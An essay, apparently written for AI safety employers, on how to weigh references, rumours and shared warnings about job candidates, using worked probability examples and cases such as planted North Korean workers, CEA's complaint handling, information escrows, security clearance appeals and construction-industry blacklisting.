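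Suppose Leila's story and the conference warning about Ines both concern loose talk. The probability that Ines has that fault is 47% if the warning came from Leila's story and about 88% if the two are independent.

Her supervisor says she once refused to tell a friend about a test result. If such accounts are twice as common for discreet people as for indiscreet ones, this one halves the odds that she is indiscreet, lowering the probability from 47% to about 31%. Suppose loose talk would do a harm of 10, against the usual harm of 5 from losing a good hire. The rejection threshold is then 33%, so the supervisor's account is just enough to get her the job.

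### Three vouches from one circle

The same reasoning limits how much an employer should learn from several friendly referees. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical former colleague would vouch for 60% of candidates who don't have a particular problem and 30% of those who do. One vouch halves the odds that the candidate has the problem, and three independent vouches cut those odds to an eighth.

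Vouches from three friends who worked in the same office are not independent, because the friends saw the same behaviour, heard the same stories, and may have formed their opinion of the candidate together. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much such agreement is worth in a simple model where three reports come from one underlying source and each is right 65% of the time. As the correlation between the reports rises from 0 to 1, the value of all three agreeing falls from that of three independent reports to that of one. The table applies those weights to the invented vouches by raising one half to the power of the weight, which is only an analogy.

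| Correlation between the three vouches | Independent vouches they are worth | Risk of a serious breach (0.5% before) | Risk of loose talk (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.15% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.21% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25% | 5.3% |

A modest correlation does most of the damage. At 0.3, the second and third vouches together already add less than one independent vouch would.

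Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown the general result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which is that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the sources' errors follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, then k sources are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a fourth friend raises the equivalent number of independent sources from 1.36 to 1.43. Adding a referee from a different workplace, whose errors were independent of theirs, would raise it to 2.36. After two favorable calls to the same office, the manager should therefore look for someone outside it.

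She can also overcorrect. Counting the whole circle of friends as one source is right only if they are copying each other exactly. Otherwise it discards what each of them noticed alone. Shao and colleagues tested this rule on AI language models by telling them to count each source once. When the errors in the reports were independent, two models that followed the instruction almost perfectly gave less accurate probabilities than they had without it.

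### Candidates who prepare their references

All of these calculations assume that people with a problem leave traces that former colleagues may notice and report. But a candidate planted by a foreign state or criminal group can arrange what the employer hears.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts that used the company's models to invent job applicants, in a scheme that resembled known North Korean operations. The operators also invented "support" personas, which gave the applicants references and referred them for jobs. If an employer had called three of these referees, all three references would have come from the same operation.

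Some planted candidates also use other people's real histories. Okta, which sells identity software, tracked a suspected North Korean worker who passed off a real person's LinkedIn profile as his own. The employer listed on the profile would have confirmed that someone by that name had worked there. Okta advises recruiters to call a referee's organisation through its main switchboard and ask for a detail that isn't public, such as the name of the person's last manager.

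In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 found that it had hired such a worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, reports that the company had held four video interviews, run a background check and verified references. The background check came back clean because the man was using an American's stolen identity. Software on his work laptop sent alerts when he began loading malware, and KnowBe4's security team isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first one. As a new employee, he had no access to production systems.

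Attempts are common. The security firm Nisos traced at least 166,893 applications in about nine months to a single North Korean group, which received at least 76 job offers, or roughly one for every 2,200. The group's success shows that prepared candidates get through ordinary hiring, but not how often anyone plants a candidate to steal model weights, because the group mostly wanted salaries.

Good references can't reassure an employer that a candidate isn't a plant, and may even be slight evidence that the candidate is one. Suppose every planted candidate has three glowing references, and so do a fifth of honest candidates. Three glowing references then multiply the odds of a plant by five. If one finalist in 10,000 is a plant, the risk rises to about one in 2,000. That is still far too low to hold good references against anyone, but the employer has to reduce the risk by other methods,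 such as checking identity in person and finding its own referees.

Those methods still fail when the person and the career are both genuine. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan collect cases from nuclear sites, banks and bodyguard units, and warn against assuming that background checks will solve the problem. In many thefts, the employee gave no sign of being untrustworthy until long after being hired. Other insiders act under duress. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves seized the families of two bank managers and took £26 million from a vault that only the two managers together could open. A reference calling either manager completely honest would not have prevented the theft.

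Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *AI Security Priorities* that the commercial checks most technology companies use cannot identify a candidate's foreign intelligence contacts or vulnerability to coercion. They want periodic government-style vetting for lab staff in sensitive roles. This would help with some of these cases, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cautions that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

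The 40% detection rate in the main example is therefore probably too high. If two of the five people who would commit a breach are planted or will turn only after they are hired, and they attract warnings no more often than honest candidates do, the detection rate falls to 26%. The chance that a warned candidate would commit a breach then falls from about 4% to about 2.5%.

### How far the answers depend on the guesses

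The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Risk after one warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates who would commit a serious breach | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2% | 0.8% to 14% |
| Warnings about those candidates | 40% | 20% to 60% | 2% to 6% |
| Warnings about everyone else | 5% | 10% to 2% | 2% to 9% |

If all three guesses are wrong in the same direction, the risk could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 38%. The rejection thresholds of 2.4% and 4.8% are well inside that range, so an employer shouldn't reject anyone because the calculated risk is 4% and the limit is 3%. In every combination in the table, a single warning of a serious breach is more likely to be wrong than right, and a clean check removes at most about three-fifths of the risk.

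The rate of false warnings also differs between people. Someone who has complained about a powerful colleague or publicly criticised a former employer may attract hostile stories for reasons unrelated to secrets. If 15% of harmless people in that position have a warning against them, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to less than 3, and the risk after a warning is about 1.3%.

An employer can use its own records to estimate how often harmless candidates attract a warning. When a problem is rare, almost every candidate is harmless, so the share of all candidates who attract a warning is nearly the same as the share of harmless ones who do. In the example, the two figures are 5.2% and 5%. A nonprofit that recorded every check for a few years, including those on people it rejected, would learn whether it hears something bad about one candidate in fifty or one in five. If it is one in five, a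 candidate with a warning would have less than a 3% chance of being a real offender, even if every real offender attracted a warning.

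## Investigating a warning and hearing the candidate

A warning that is more likely wrong than right can still be worth following up, because a few questions may reveal what it is based on. The manager has two reports against Ines: Leila's remark about parties, and someone's advice at a conference to be a bit careful. These alone don't give the manager enough reason to reject Ines or to dismiss the worry.

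### From a report to a decision

The manager first separates what each person witnessed from what they heard from others. Leila herself twice heard Ines describe results. The researcher at the conference witnessed nothing and passed on advice that mentioned no event. The manager can't investigate "be careful" without knowing what Ines is supposed to have done, when, and in front of whom.

To find out, she traces the warning to its source. She asks her own colleague for the researcher's exact words, then asks the researcher who told them the story and whether that person was present. A researcher who won't give a name can still ask the original source to ring her. At each step she should ask what people know without repeating the accusation, so that she doesn't spread the rumour. If the source rings and was at one of the parties Leila described, the manager should count the call as a second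 account of the same evening rather than a second incident.

Once the manager knows what the story is, she should ask whether it would change her decision about this job if it were true. Careless talk about results would change it. If the source had described a bitter break-up instead, she could stop there and leave it out of her notes.

The manager needs permission from the people who told her the story before she raises it with Ines. She can read Leila the exact sentence she wants to use, since a source who is nervous about "telling Ines" may accept a sentence with no name or date in it. It is easier to agree on terms before a referee says anything. If the manager opens every call by explaining that she will raise anything serious with the candidate without naming the source, referees can take that into account when deciding what to tell her.

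She then tells Ines that people remember her describing unpublished results at parties, and asks what happened. Ines should have a day or two to check her records and the chance to name people who would know. Suppose Ines answers that one set of results had already been online for a week, and that describing the other was a mistake, for which her supervisor told her off. The manager can check the posting date in a minute and ring the supervisor about the mistake. A flat denial would have helped Ines much less, because guilty people often deny accusations too.

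If both checks support Ines's account, she had one real lapse, which she admitted and, as far as her supervisor knows, has not repeated. The manager offers her the job and starts her on a small share of the test questions. If Ines had seen nothing wrong with what she did, the manager would have had good reason to reject her for the same lapse.

Finally, the manager adds to her notes what Ines answered, what the checks found, and why she decided as she did. She should do this even when a warning comes to nothing. Otherwise the next colleague who hears the rumour will have to start again.

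### Gossip when the facts are already known

The manager already has a work test, an interview and a supervisor's account, so she could avoid this trouble by ignoring the vague remark. Experiments suggest that ignoring it would be harder than she might expect.

Sommerfeld (2008), *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, includes an experiment that he and three colleagues first published in 2007. In groups of nine, 126 students played a computer game in which they repeatedly chose whether to help another player. When students saw six of the other player's past decisions and nothing else, 62% helped. Adding a positive comment that supposedly described the same decisions raised this to 75%, and adding a negative one lowered it to 50%. The researchers had predicted that students would ignore the comments, which contained no new facts.

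Elsewhere in the game, each extra generous decision in a player's record raised the share of students who helped by about nine percentage points. By that measure, one negative sentence reduced helping about as much as one or two refusals out of six decisions.

Another result suggests that people who plan to discount unreliable sources may fail to do so. In some rounds, students saw a comment about a player along with a second comment that praised or criticised the first comment's writer. The second comment made no significant difference to whether they helped, although the experiment was large enough to detect an effect as big as the earlier one.

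Hearing from more people can help. In Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski's *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (2008), 132 students decided whether to give money to a player after reading either one comment about that player or three by different writers. Their giving matched the player's real record more closely when they read three comments, and when the comments conflicted, they tended to follow the majority. But each writer had seen the player's record directly, unlike people who pass on a story they have heard.

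Later experiments looked at why people gossip falsely. In *Nasty and Noble Notes*, an observer saw one player's choice and could report it to the next player, truthfully or not. The study varied how the observer's payoff depended on the two players and found that this dependence drove self-serving gossip. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, listeners were good at detecting gossipers' lies, though they may not have rewarded honest gossipers. The manager should therefore ask what the researcher at the conference stands to gain, for instance whether they and Ines have applied for the same grant.

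A manager might resist gossip better than students in a game, who have little at stake and can't ring anyone to ask questions. But the students had a complete record in front of them, which no manager has. An easy precaution is to write down an assessment of the work test and interview before hearing any gossip. If a rumour later proves false, the manager can go back to that assessment.

### A year of cases at the Centre for Effective Altruism

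The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA movement and runs its main conferences, has a community health team that handles complaints about people in the movement. *Our team’s work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) describes in unusual detail this work, which Julia Wise had done since 2016. When she can speak openly, her method resembles the steps above. She asks the person who complained whether she may talk to the person the complaint is about, then tells that person the account she has heard and asks what they want to add. The two typically agree on the basics of what happened but emphasise different parts.

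Sometimes the person who complained refuses. Wise illustrates this with "Steve", a composite of several real cases. Steve's former partner said he had acted in an intimidating way during an argument. Someone from an area where he used to live said he had a bad reputation in several local groups for pushy behaviour. A third person, who lived in the same area, said Steve had pressured them to let him stay in their home when they wanted him out. All three wanted to remain anonymous to Steve. When he applied to attend EA Global, a CEA conference, Wise told him he could not come to CEA events because of multiple concerns, and that she could not say what they were.

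The evidence against Steve is uneven. The former partner and the host gave first-hand accounts of separate events, but his bad reputation could have come from people repeating the host's story. Steve might have had a good answer to any of these concerns. Wise accepts that such restrictions are unfair if the concerns are false or overblown. She weighed that against her sources' distrust of Steve, their fear of retaliation and their wish to stay out of an ugly public debate.

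In such cases, Wise often keeps the person out of CEA events and sometimes tells a local organiser what type of concern she has heard. She also privately advises against the person for some roles, such as community organising, though usually not for research or writing. Keeping this private limits the damage to the person's reputation if the concerns are unfounded. But someone who loses a role this way may never learn that Wise advised against them, whereas Steve at least knew he had been turned away.

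It makes sense to vary the advice by role, but an AI safety employer would have to divide the roles differently. Someone who pressures people in their homes is more dangerous leading a group of newcomers than writing papers. In hazardous biology, though, the research job may be the more dangerous one, and the employer can infer little from pushiness about whether the person keeps secrets.

Wise also lists a year of cases from about 2021. She counts 19, although the list has 20 entries. Only three describe excluding someone from a conference or an online group. In four, the team took no action or declined to help, and most of the others ended in advice, a conversation or an apology. Nearly all concern personal conduct, and none mentions leaked information, so the list is more useful as a guide to handling cases than to the problems a laboratory would face.

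In three entries, Wise looked into an accusation and found it overstated. In one, someone had publicly called a community member abusive, and after talking to both, Wise thought the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong. In another, she judged that the alleged abuse amounted to bad relationship choices.

In the third, a grantmaking body told Wise it had heard reports of misconduct by someone in its field, but it knew only a very vague summary. Wise tracked down the source of the concern and learned that it was more minor than the summary had made it sound. With permission, she told the grantmakers concretely what it was. The person who had originally raised the concern then asked her to join a call with the person it was about, and the two explained their perspectives to each other.

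"Misconduct" can mean anything from rudeness to assault, so a funder that hears only the word is likely to imagine something bad enough to justify the warning. Once the grantmakers knew the facts, they could decide how much those facts mattered. If they had quietly turned the person down instead, nobody would have discovered the exaggeration.

Three in 20 is not an error rate for accusations, because Wise was the only judge and, when a source forbade her to ask questions, she had little chance to find that the accusation was less serious than it first seemed.

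### How the team handles confidences now

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets sources limit their information to one member of the team, allow the accused person to hear a summary of the type of concern, or ask the team to do nothing unless further complaints arrive. If several people report the same thing and only some agree to share it, the team may use the accounts of those who agree.

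The team may break a confidence if someone is in serious danger, and had done so once between 2015 and the policy's publication. It may also have to share information for legal reasons. It knew of one such case, and everyone concerned had consented. The team admits a few mistakes, some of which happened because nobody had discussed how much confidentiality the source wanted. An employer can avoid that mistake by agreeing on confidentiality terms at the start of each call.

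According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Wise now manages the team and is one of its three main contacts, along with Catherine Low and Charlotte Darnell. Staff try to hand over complaints about their close friends, housemates, current or past partners, and anyone who has funded them personally. If a complaint concerns someone with power over the team, such as a major funder, the team discusses alternatives, including an outside second opinion, with CEA's leadership or lawyers. Complaints about the team itself go to Wise, her manager or the head of CEA, all of whom work for the same organisation.

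By default, the team also does not use unflattering information against a person who disclosed it privately and is the only source. In one invented example, Ben admits to lying on a grant application, and the team only talks to him about it. If a coworker later reports the same lie, the team feels freer to act. An employer can't ignore an admission that bears directly on the job, but it should be gentler about a lapse the candidate volunteered than one the candidate hid. Otherwise, candidates will soon stop disclosing their lapses.

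### Protecting the source or hearing the accused

The best argument for protecting sources is that employers would not hear from them otherwise. Someone who warns an employer usually gains nothing and, in a small field, may suffer for it for years. Wise notes that some institutions, such as universities, let staff break a confidence for the good of the community. She won't do this, because the source and others they talk to would be much less willing to report problems in future. If she is right, a strict right of reply would often achieve little, because people would not make the complaint in the first place.

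The best argument for the right of reply is that it makes decisions more accurate. An accused person often knows a fact that settles the matter, such as the date when results went online, and a careful employer may not discover it any other way. Wise reports that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her understanding of events a lot. When she can't ask them, she doesn't find out whether it would have changed. She is also unlikely to learn of a mistake later, because a person she wrongly excluded has no way to prove it and may be afraid to complain publicly about a team that advises funders. Secrecy protects malicious sources as well as frightened ones, and people who have behaved badly can't easily change if nobody tells them what they did.

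The conflict is greatest when only one person could have told the story, as with Steve's argument with his partner. Careless talk usually has several witnesses, so an employer can often describe the behaviour without revealing who reported it. For most posts, an employer therefore should not reject someone over an accusation it won't describe to them.

Jobs with custody of model weights may be an exception, because even a small risk can be too high. If a first-hand witness reports something serious and forbids any disclosure, the employer could reasonably turn the candidate down for the job. It should still tell the candidate that an unresolved concern contributed to the decision, consider them for less sensitive work, and treat the accusation as unproved.

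### Partial remedies

An employer that can't reveal the details may still be able to tell the candidate the type of concern. If Ines knew only that someone doubted her discretion, she could explain how she handles confidential files and name people who have watched her do it. She couldn't point out that the results were already online, because she wouldn't know which results the complaint was about. So knowing the type of concern helps a candidate respond to a general doubt, but rarely lets her correct a specific mistake.

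An independent reviewer can hear the details on the candidate's behalf. The reviewer speaks to the source in confidence, checks whether the story rests on hearsay or a grudge, and asks the candidate questions broad enough not to identify anyone. Independent reviewers are hard to find in a field where people share offices, funders and houses, so a small nonprofit might have to look outside the field. The candidate must also trust a stranger to argue against an accusation the candidate has not seen.

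A time limit reduces the harm of a wrong decision. In one of Wise's cases, the team barred someone from the next conference and left later events undecided. An employer could let a rejected candidate reapply after a year, and stop counting an unproved warning after two years unless new evidence emerges. Time limits suit carelessness, which people can outgrow, better than serious misconduct. Wise clarified in 2023 that by second chances she had meant situations such as inappropriate comments, not assault.

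### Holding a complaint until another matches it

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose protecting sources through a trusted intermediary, who keeps each complaint sealed until a set number about the same person have arrived, then forwards them all together. They were thinking mainly of sexual harassment at universities, where the first person to complain faces the greatest risk of retaliation and may be unsure whether the behaviour was serious enough to report. People who complain can't see whether the intermediary already holds a complaint, so a second one is unlikely to copy the first unless the two people have colluded.

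To estimate the effect, Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harass between one and four students, using guesses they collected informally from professors and students. Each victim had a 10% chance of making the first complaint directly. When an escrow was available, 5% of those who would have complained directly used it instead, as did 15% of those who would have stayed silent. The escrow released the complaints once it held two.

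| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance of investigation with escrow | Deposits that stay sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |
| Average | 27.3% | 31.2% | 74% |

The escrow helps most against people who offend repeatedly. It slightly protects a person who offends once, because some complaints that would have led to an investigation are never released. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors complain directly at any time.

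With the same inputs, each witness to careless handling of secrets has about a 14% chance of making a deposit (5% of the 10% who would complain directly plus 15% of the other 90%). If three colleagues saw a candidate's carelessness, at least two of them would make a deposit only about 5% of the time. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a more flexible design, in which each person chooses how many matching complaints must exist before theirs is released, and several parties jointly keep it secret until then. A witness to something serious could ask for only one match.

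The nonprofit Callisto already runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at US universities. It asks a survivor for the state where the incident happened, contact details and something that uniquely identifies the offender, such as a phone number. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) describe the current version, which opened nationally in October 2023 to anyone with a university email address. When two entries match, a legal counsellor checks them and contacts each survivor separately, and the survivors decide what to do. The check matters because offenders often enter their own identifiers, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them.

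Most entries in an escrow go unmatched. Callisto reported in 2018 that 10% of the records in its escrow had matched since 2015, and it reports 15% for a two-year pilot of the newer system. An escrow also needs reliable funding for as long as it holds complaints, and Callisto once announced that it would probably have to close for lack of money.

Callisto accepts entries only from people who experienced the harm directly. That would be a good rule for an AI safety escrow too, because it would exclude the conference researcher's second-hand story. But a match does not give the accused a hearing. In Callisto's system, the accused learns of the entries only if the survivors decide to act and mention them, so whoever receives matched complaints still has to investigate. An escrow seems worth trying for repeated bullying or harassment in the field, but it is a poor place for evidence that someone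 has copied model weights, which a witness should report at once. The escrow's operator would also hold a list of accused people, which carries the risks of sharing warnings among employers.

### What a refused clearance applicant can do

The US government gives people it refuses a security clearance much more than Steve received. Executive Order 12968, as summarised in ClearanceJobs' *Due process for denying or revoking security clearance* (2020), requires the agency to explain its decision in a document commonly known as a Statement of Reasons. The applicant can reply in writing, ask for a review, and request the documents behind the decision, which the agency must supply within 30 days. The applicant also has the right to appear in person before an authority other than the one that investigated.

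Employees of defence contractors can have a hearing before a judge. *DOHA Hearings*, a guide to that process, warns that they have only 20 days to answer the Statement of Reasons under oath. The government must produce "more than a scintilla" of evidence, but need not show that its case is more likely true than false. The judge can't compel a favourable witness to attend, and the appeal board accepts no new evidence, so the employee has to gather evidence and witnesses quickly.

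Appeals change some outcomes. Government Executive's *Access Denied* (1997) gives Defense Department figures for fiscal 1995. That year, 20 of the 135 people who appealed against being denied a clearance won, as did 47 of the 228 who appealed against losing one, for an overall success rate of 18%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials and revocations that were mistaken may have been lower.

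These rights have important exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Denial or revocation of eligibility for access to classified information*, which covers the Justice Department, requires a "comprehensive and detailed" explanation, but only as far as national security and other law permit. Federal News Network (2026) reported in January that the Air Force was ending hearings for people refused access to special access programmes, which protect especially sensitive secrets. It was unclear whether those people could see the damaging information or answer it in writing.

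Courts offer little help in disputes over security clearances. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) describes a man who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit in April, citing a 1988 Supreme Court decision that limits how far judges can review clearances.

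The rule about a separate authority disrupted Pentagon clearance reviews in 2026, because the Pentagon's main investigating agency had begun to hold review hearings itself. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon legal opinion ends DCSA security clearance hearing program* (2026) reports that a government legal opinion found this contrary to the executive order, and that the Pentagon's general counsel declared the resulting decisions void. Under the Department of War memorandum voiding them, another office reviews the cases people lost for denials of due process, and the cases people won for errors that may have harmed national security. Some of the people who won may have to go through a second hearing.

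Even a six-person nonprofit, which can't hold hearings before a judge, can have someone besides the investigator weigh the evidence. When a warning may keep a candidate from getting the job, the manager could send the candidate a half-page description of the concern and allow a week for a reply. A colleague who made none of the reference calls would then read the description and the reply and advise the manager before she decides.

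## Passing warnings between organisations and the risk of blacklists

Suppose the nonprofit hires Ines, and six months later she applies to join a policy group's advisory panel, which reads draft legislation. The group's director messages the manager, who is a friend, to ask whether there is anything he should know about Ines. The manager's notes describe one careless conversation, which Ines admitted and, as far as anyone knows, has not repeated. The manager replies that there was a small concern about discretion but that Ines has been fine.

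The director has another good candidate and picks that person instead of Ines. When a funder asks him about Ines the next year, he mentions some concern about her discretion. The funder's colleague remembers her as someone who leaks. Nobody lied, but each person left out something that seemed minor, such as Ines's admission or her good record since. The colleague's version includes no specific event, so nobody can check it, and Ines can't answer it because she doesn't know about it. If she did find out, everyone except the manager could truthfully say they had only repeated what they heard, and the manager doesn't know how far her remark has spread.

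The warning is also no longer connected to the job it was about. The manager dealt with the lapse by limiting which test questions Ines could see, but a reputation for leaking would count against her anywhere, even in a job where she handled only public material.

### What sharing does to mistakes

The best argument for passing on warnings is that repeat offenders otherwise move from one employer to the next. Someone who harasses colleagues can resign before anyone records it, the old employer confirms only the dates of employment, and the new one never learns about the harassment. An employer that hears about the earlier conduct can at least ask about it.

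The invented rates used earlier show both the benefit and the danger of passing warnings between organisations. At those rates, an employer hears a warning about 40% of the people who would commit a serious breach and 5% of everyone else. Suppose a specialism has ten employers, a candidate applies to all of them, and each employer hears its warnings independently.

| How the ten employers decide | Would-be offenders rejected by all ten | Harmless people rejected by all ten |
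|---|---|---|
| Each uses only what it hears itself | 0.01% | Almost none |
| All rely on one employer's check | 40% | 5% |
| All reject anyone with a warning at any of the ten | 99% | 40% |
| All reject anyone with warnings at two or more | 95% | 9% |

When employers don't share warnings, almost every offender gets hired somewhere, but a harmless person who loses one job to a false warning can find another. Sharing warnings stops more offenders, but a false warning then shuts a harmless person out of the whole specialism.

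The rule requiring two warnings mostly excludes the wrong people when the fault is rare. If 5 candidates in 1,000 would commit a serious breach, it excludes about 5 offenders and 86 harmless people. It does better with a more common fault, such as loose talk. If 100 candidates in 1,000 have that fault, it excludes about 95 of them and 78 people without it. These figures overstate how well the rule works, because warnings in a small field are seldom independent.

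### The Consulting Association

From the early 1970s until 2009, many of Britain's biggest building companies shared a secret file on workers. GMB's *Apology for blacklisted workers* reproduces an account of the scheme that the workers' lawyer read to the High Court in May 2016. GMB is a trade union whose members were among the claimants, but the companies' barrister accepted the whole account.

The file began at the Economic League, which kept records on supposed left-wing activists. After the League closed in 1993, some of the companies founded the Consulting Association to continue its work. The construction firm Sir Robert McAlpine contributed £10,000, and Ian Kerr, who had been at the League since 1969, ran the Association.

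Companies sent Kerr the names of job applicants they wanted to check, usually through one senior person in the personnel department. Kerr looked up each name in an alphabetical index and, if he found a card, passed on what was written there. Personnel Today's *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal* reports that, according to the UK's data regulator, companies paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each individual's details. At £2.20 a name, consulting the file was cheaper than ringing someone who had worked with the applicant. A court later heard that 44 companies had paid about £500,000 over five years, according to the workplace safety magazine Hazards.

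The cards typically held a worker's address, national insurance number and trade, along with suspected political views, union activity or complaints about safety. A few mentioned health or personal relationships. Extracts in the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment*, a 2013 report by British MPs, describe one worker who "showed signs of militancy over safety" and another who "could perhaps be a son of" someone else. One entry covered at least 500 people believed to have worked on an extension of London's Jubilee Line. The MP Ian Davidson had time to read only about a fifth of the material and picked the extracts from that, so they can't show how common such entries were.

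Some extracts show that a vague remark could stay on a worker's card for years. One man worked on the Jubilee Line from 1997 to 1999, and his card recorded that he "allowed himself to be drawn along" by events there and was not in the front line. The card also lists seven companies that did not employ him between 2001 and 2008. Another worker asked a friend who was a project manager why a company had turned him down in 2005. The friend told him he had failed the company's security check, and also vouched for him as one of the best workers on the site, punctual and never reprimanded in six years. The company's response was to "note and monitor" the situation.

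These workers couldn't respond to what was on their cards because they didn't know the cards existed. Each entry usually ended with a code for the company that had supplied it, but the code identified the source only to the people running the file. A code like this doesn't make the source meaningfully accountable for the warning, because the worker has nobody to question and the source has no reason to correct the entry.

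The regulator's investigators raided Kerr's office in February 2009 and found records on 3,213 people. ICO's *Construction employment deny list*, the regulator's history of the case, says the regulator then let people on the database see their details, which helped them sue. The companies settled in 2016. GMB put the total at around £75 million for 771 claimants, including an estimated £25 million in legal costs, which leaves an average of about £65,000 per claimant. The claimants were fewer than a quarter of the people on file, although others had accepted smaller sums from a scheme the companies set up. More than six years after the raid, nearly half of those listed were still untraced.

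Kerr pleaded guilty to failing to register as a data controller and was fined £5,000, which McAlpine paid. The regulator did not prosecute any of the member companies. The Scottish Affairs Committee complained that two of the largest users, Skanska and Balfour Beatty, had not held any individual employee to account.

Some companies argued that the file wasn't a blacklist because they didn't automatically refuse everyone on it. The committee rightly called this "evasive wordplay". An employer who counts a secret, unchecked remark against a candidate will sometimes reject the candidate because of it, even if no rule requires that. An AI safety employer could easily make the same excuse by saying it merely takes other people's views into account.

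The companies also had money at stake. The Scottish Affairs Committee pointed out that disputes over safety or working conditions could delay a contract and trigger penalties, so firms gained by keeping out people who started such disputes. An AI developer in a hurry to release a model could likewise lose money if employees' safety objections delayed it. That is a reason to watch for this kind of exclusion, but not evidence that any developer practises it.

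### The "Shitty Media Men" list

In October 2017 Moira Donegan, a former magazine editor in New York, made a list for people with much less power than the companies the Consulting Association served. It was a Google spreadsheet where women working in the media could anonymously name men and describe their alleged sexual misconduct. CJR's *Creator of the ‘Shitty Media Men’ list goes public* (2018) quotes her as saying she wanted only a place for women to share their stories.

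Anyone with the link could edit the spreadsheet without a password. Within hours it held accusations against more than 70 men, ranging from unsolicited drunken messages to rape, according to WEKU (2018). Contributors had highlighted 14 men in red because more than one person accused them of sexual assault or rape. Donegan took the spreadsheet down after about 12 hours, but copies were already circulating, and people posted versions on Reddit and YouTube.

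The list did some of what its supporters hoped. GBH's *When the Whisper Network Goes Public* (2019) describes a writer who alleged that a freelance journalist on it had raped her and other women she knew. After the list appeared, several editors told her they would not work with him again, and some were warning other editors. A freelancer has no personnel department recording complaints, so warnings between editors may be the only thing that stops him getting more work. Several employers also investigated staff who were named, and at least one dismissed a man after a colleague made a new complaint, which allowed the employer to act on evidence it had gathered itself.

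But other people were judged on the entry alone, or believed they were. One author denied the rape accusations listed against him and said that interviewers had cancelled coverage of his new book, organisers had withdrawn invitations and his agents had dropped him. Some people close to the agents disputed that they had dropped him because of the list. Donegan had put a warning at the top of the spreadsheet, asking readers to take everything "with a grain of salt", but they had no way to tell which entries to doubt. A first-hand account of an assault looked the same as a third-hand rumour, and someone told only that a man was "on the list" couldn't tell whether he was accused of rape or of sending a creepy message.

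The author sued Donegan for defamation in 2018 and asked for at least $1.5 million. The judge allowed his lawyers to subpoena Google to identify the anonymous contributors, but Google objected. In 2020 the court refused to dismiss the case, partly because it could not rule out that Donegan had written the entry herself. A record of who wrote each entry might have answered that question, but it would also have shown the author whom to sue.

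Donegan and the writer who had sued her settled in March 2023. He said that she had paid him a six-figure sum without apologising, and he called the payment "basically an admission of guilt", according to the Associated Press' *Libel lawsuit over 'media men' list settled out of court*. The settlement does not establish her guilt. Deborah Tuerkheimer, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the Associated Press that a confidential settlement spares both sides the expense of a trial and leaves neither able to claim victory. By the time of the settlement, the writer was working in property management, after more than 20 years of making his living in the literary world.

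Tuerkheimer also argued that women turn to such lists because formal complaints have often failed them, and that even a truthful accuser may find it very hard to defend a lawsuit. Both points seem right. An AI safety organisation that wants staff to stop keeping private lists will have to give them a better place to take complaints. It should also assume that any shared document of names will leak, however small the group that starts it.

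### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small AI safety organisation that ran an incubator for new projects. From mid-2022, two former workers privately told people in the effective altruism movement that its founders had treated them badly. They asked the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose community health team handles such complaints, not to tell Nonlinear what they had said. Some organisations began to limit Nonlinear's opportunities, and the Centre stopped inviting it to present at conferences. At this stage the complaints, like other private warnings, affected decisions about people who did not know what had been said.

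Ben Pace, who managed a shared office for people in the field, heard the rumours when two of Nonlinear's staff asked to visit in early 2023. He spent several hundred hours over about six months interviewing people and collecting evidence, then published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* that September. Pace told readers at the start that he had searched for negative information. He said they should allow for this by asking how bad they would expect the worst credible material about any organisation to look.

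That is good advice but hard to follow, because few readers know what six months of searching would turn up about an ordinary employer. It also doesn't help with claims that are wrong. Within days, Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims, and Pace noted this at the top of the post. He made three relatively minor edits, listed them at the bottom, and said he would not investigate further.

The organisation published its full reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, in December. It called the post well-intentioned but said that it rested mostly on complaints from two of Nonlinear's 21 employees. That proportion is less reassuring if the other 19 mostly worked remotely, and Pace had described the two as the only employees who worked with the founders in person. Pace had also reported that one worker expected a package worth about $75,000 a year and received $1,000 a month plus living expenses. Nonlinear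 offered more useful evidence on this point by producing a written contract for $1,000 a month plus expenses. The contract shows what terms she accepted, but not what the founders had told her those expenses were worth.

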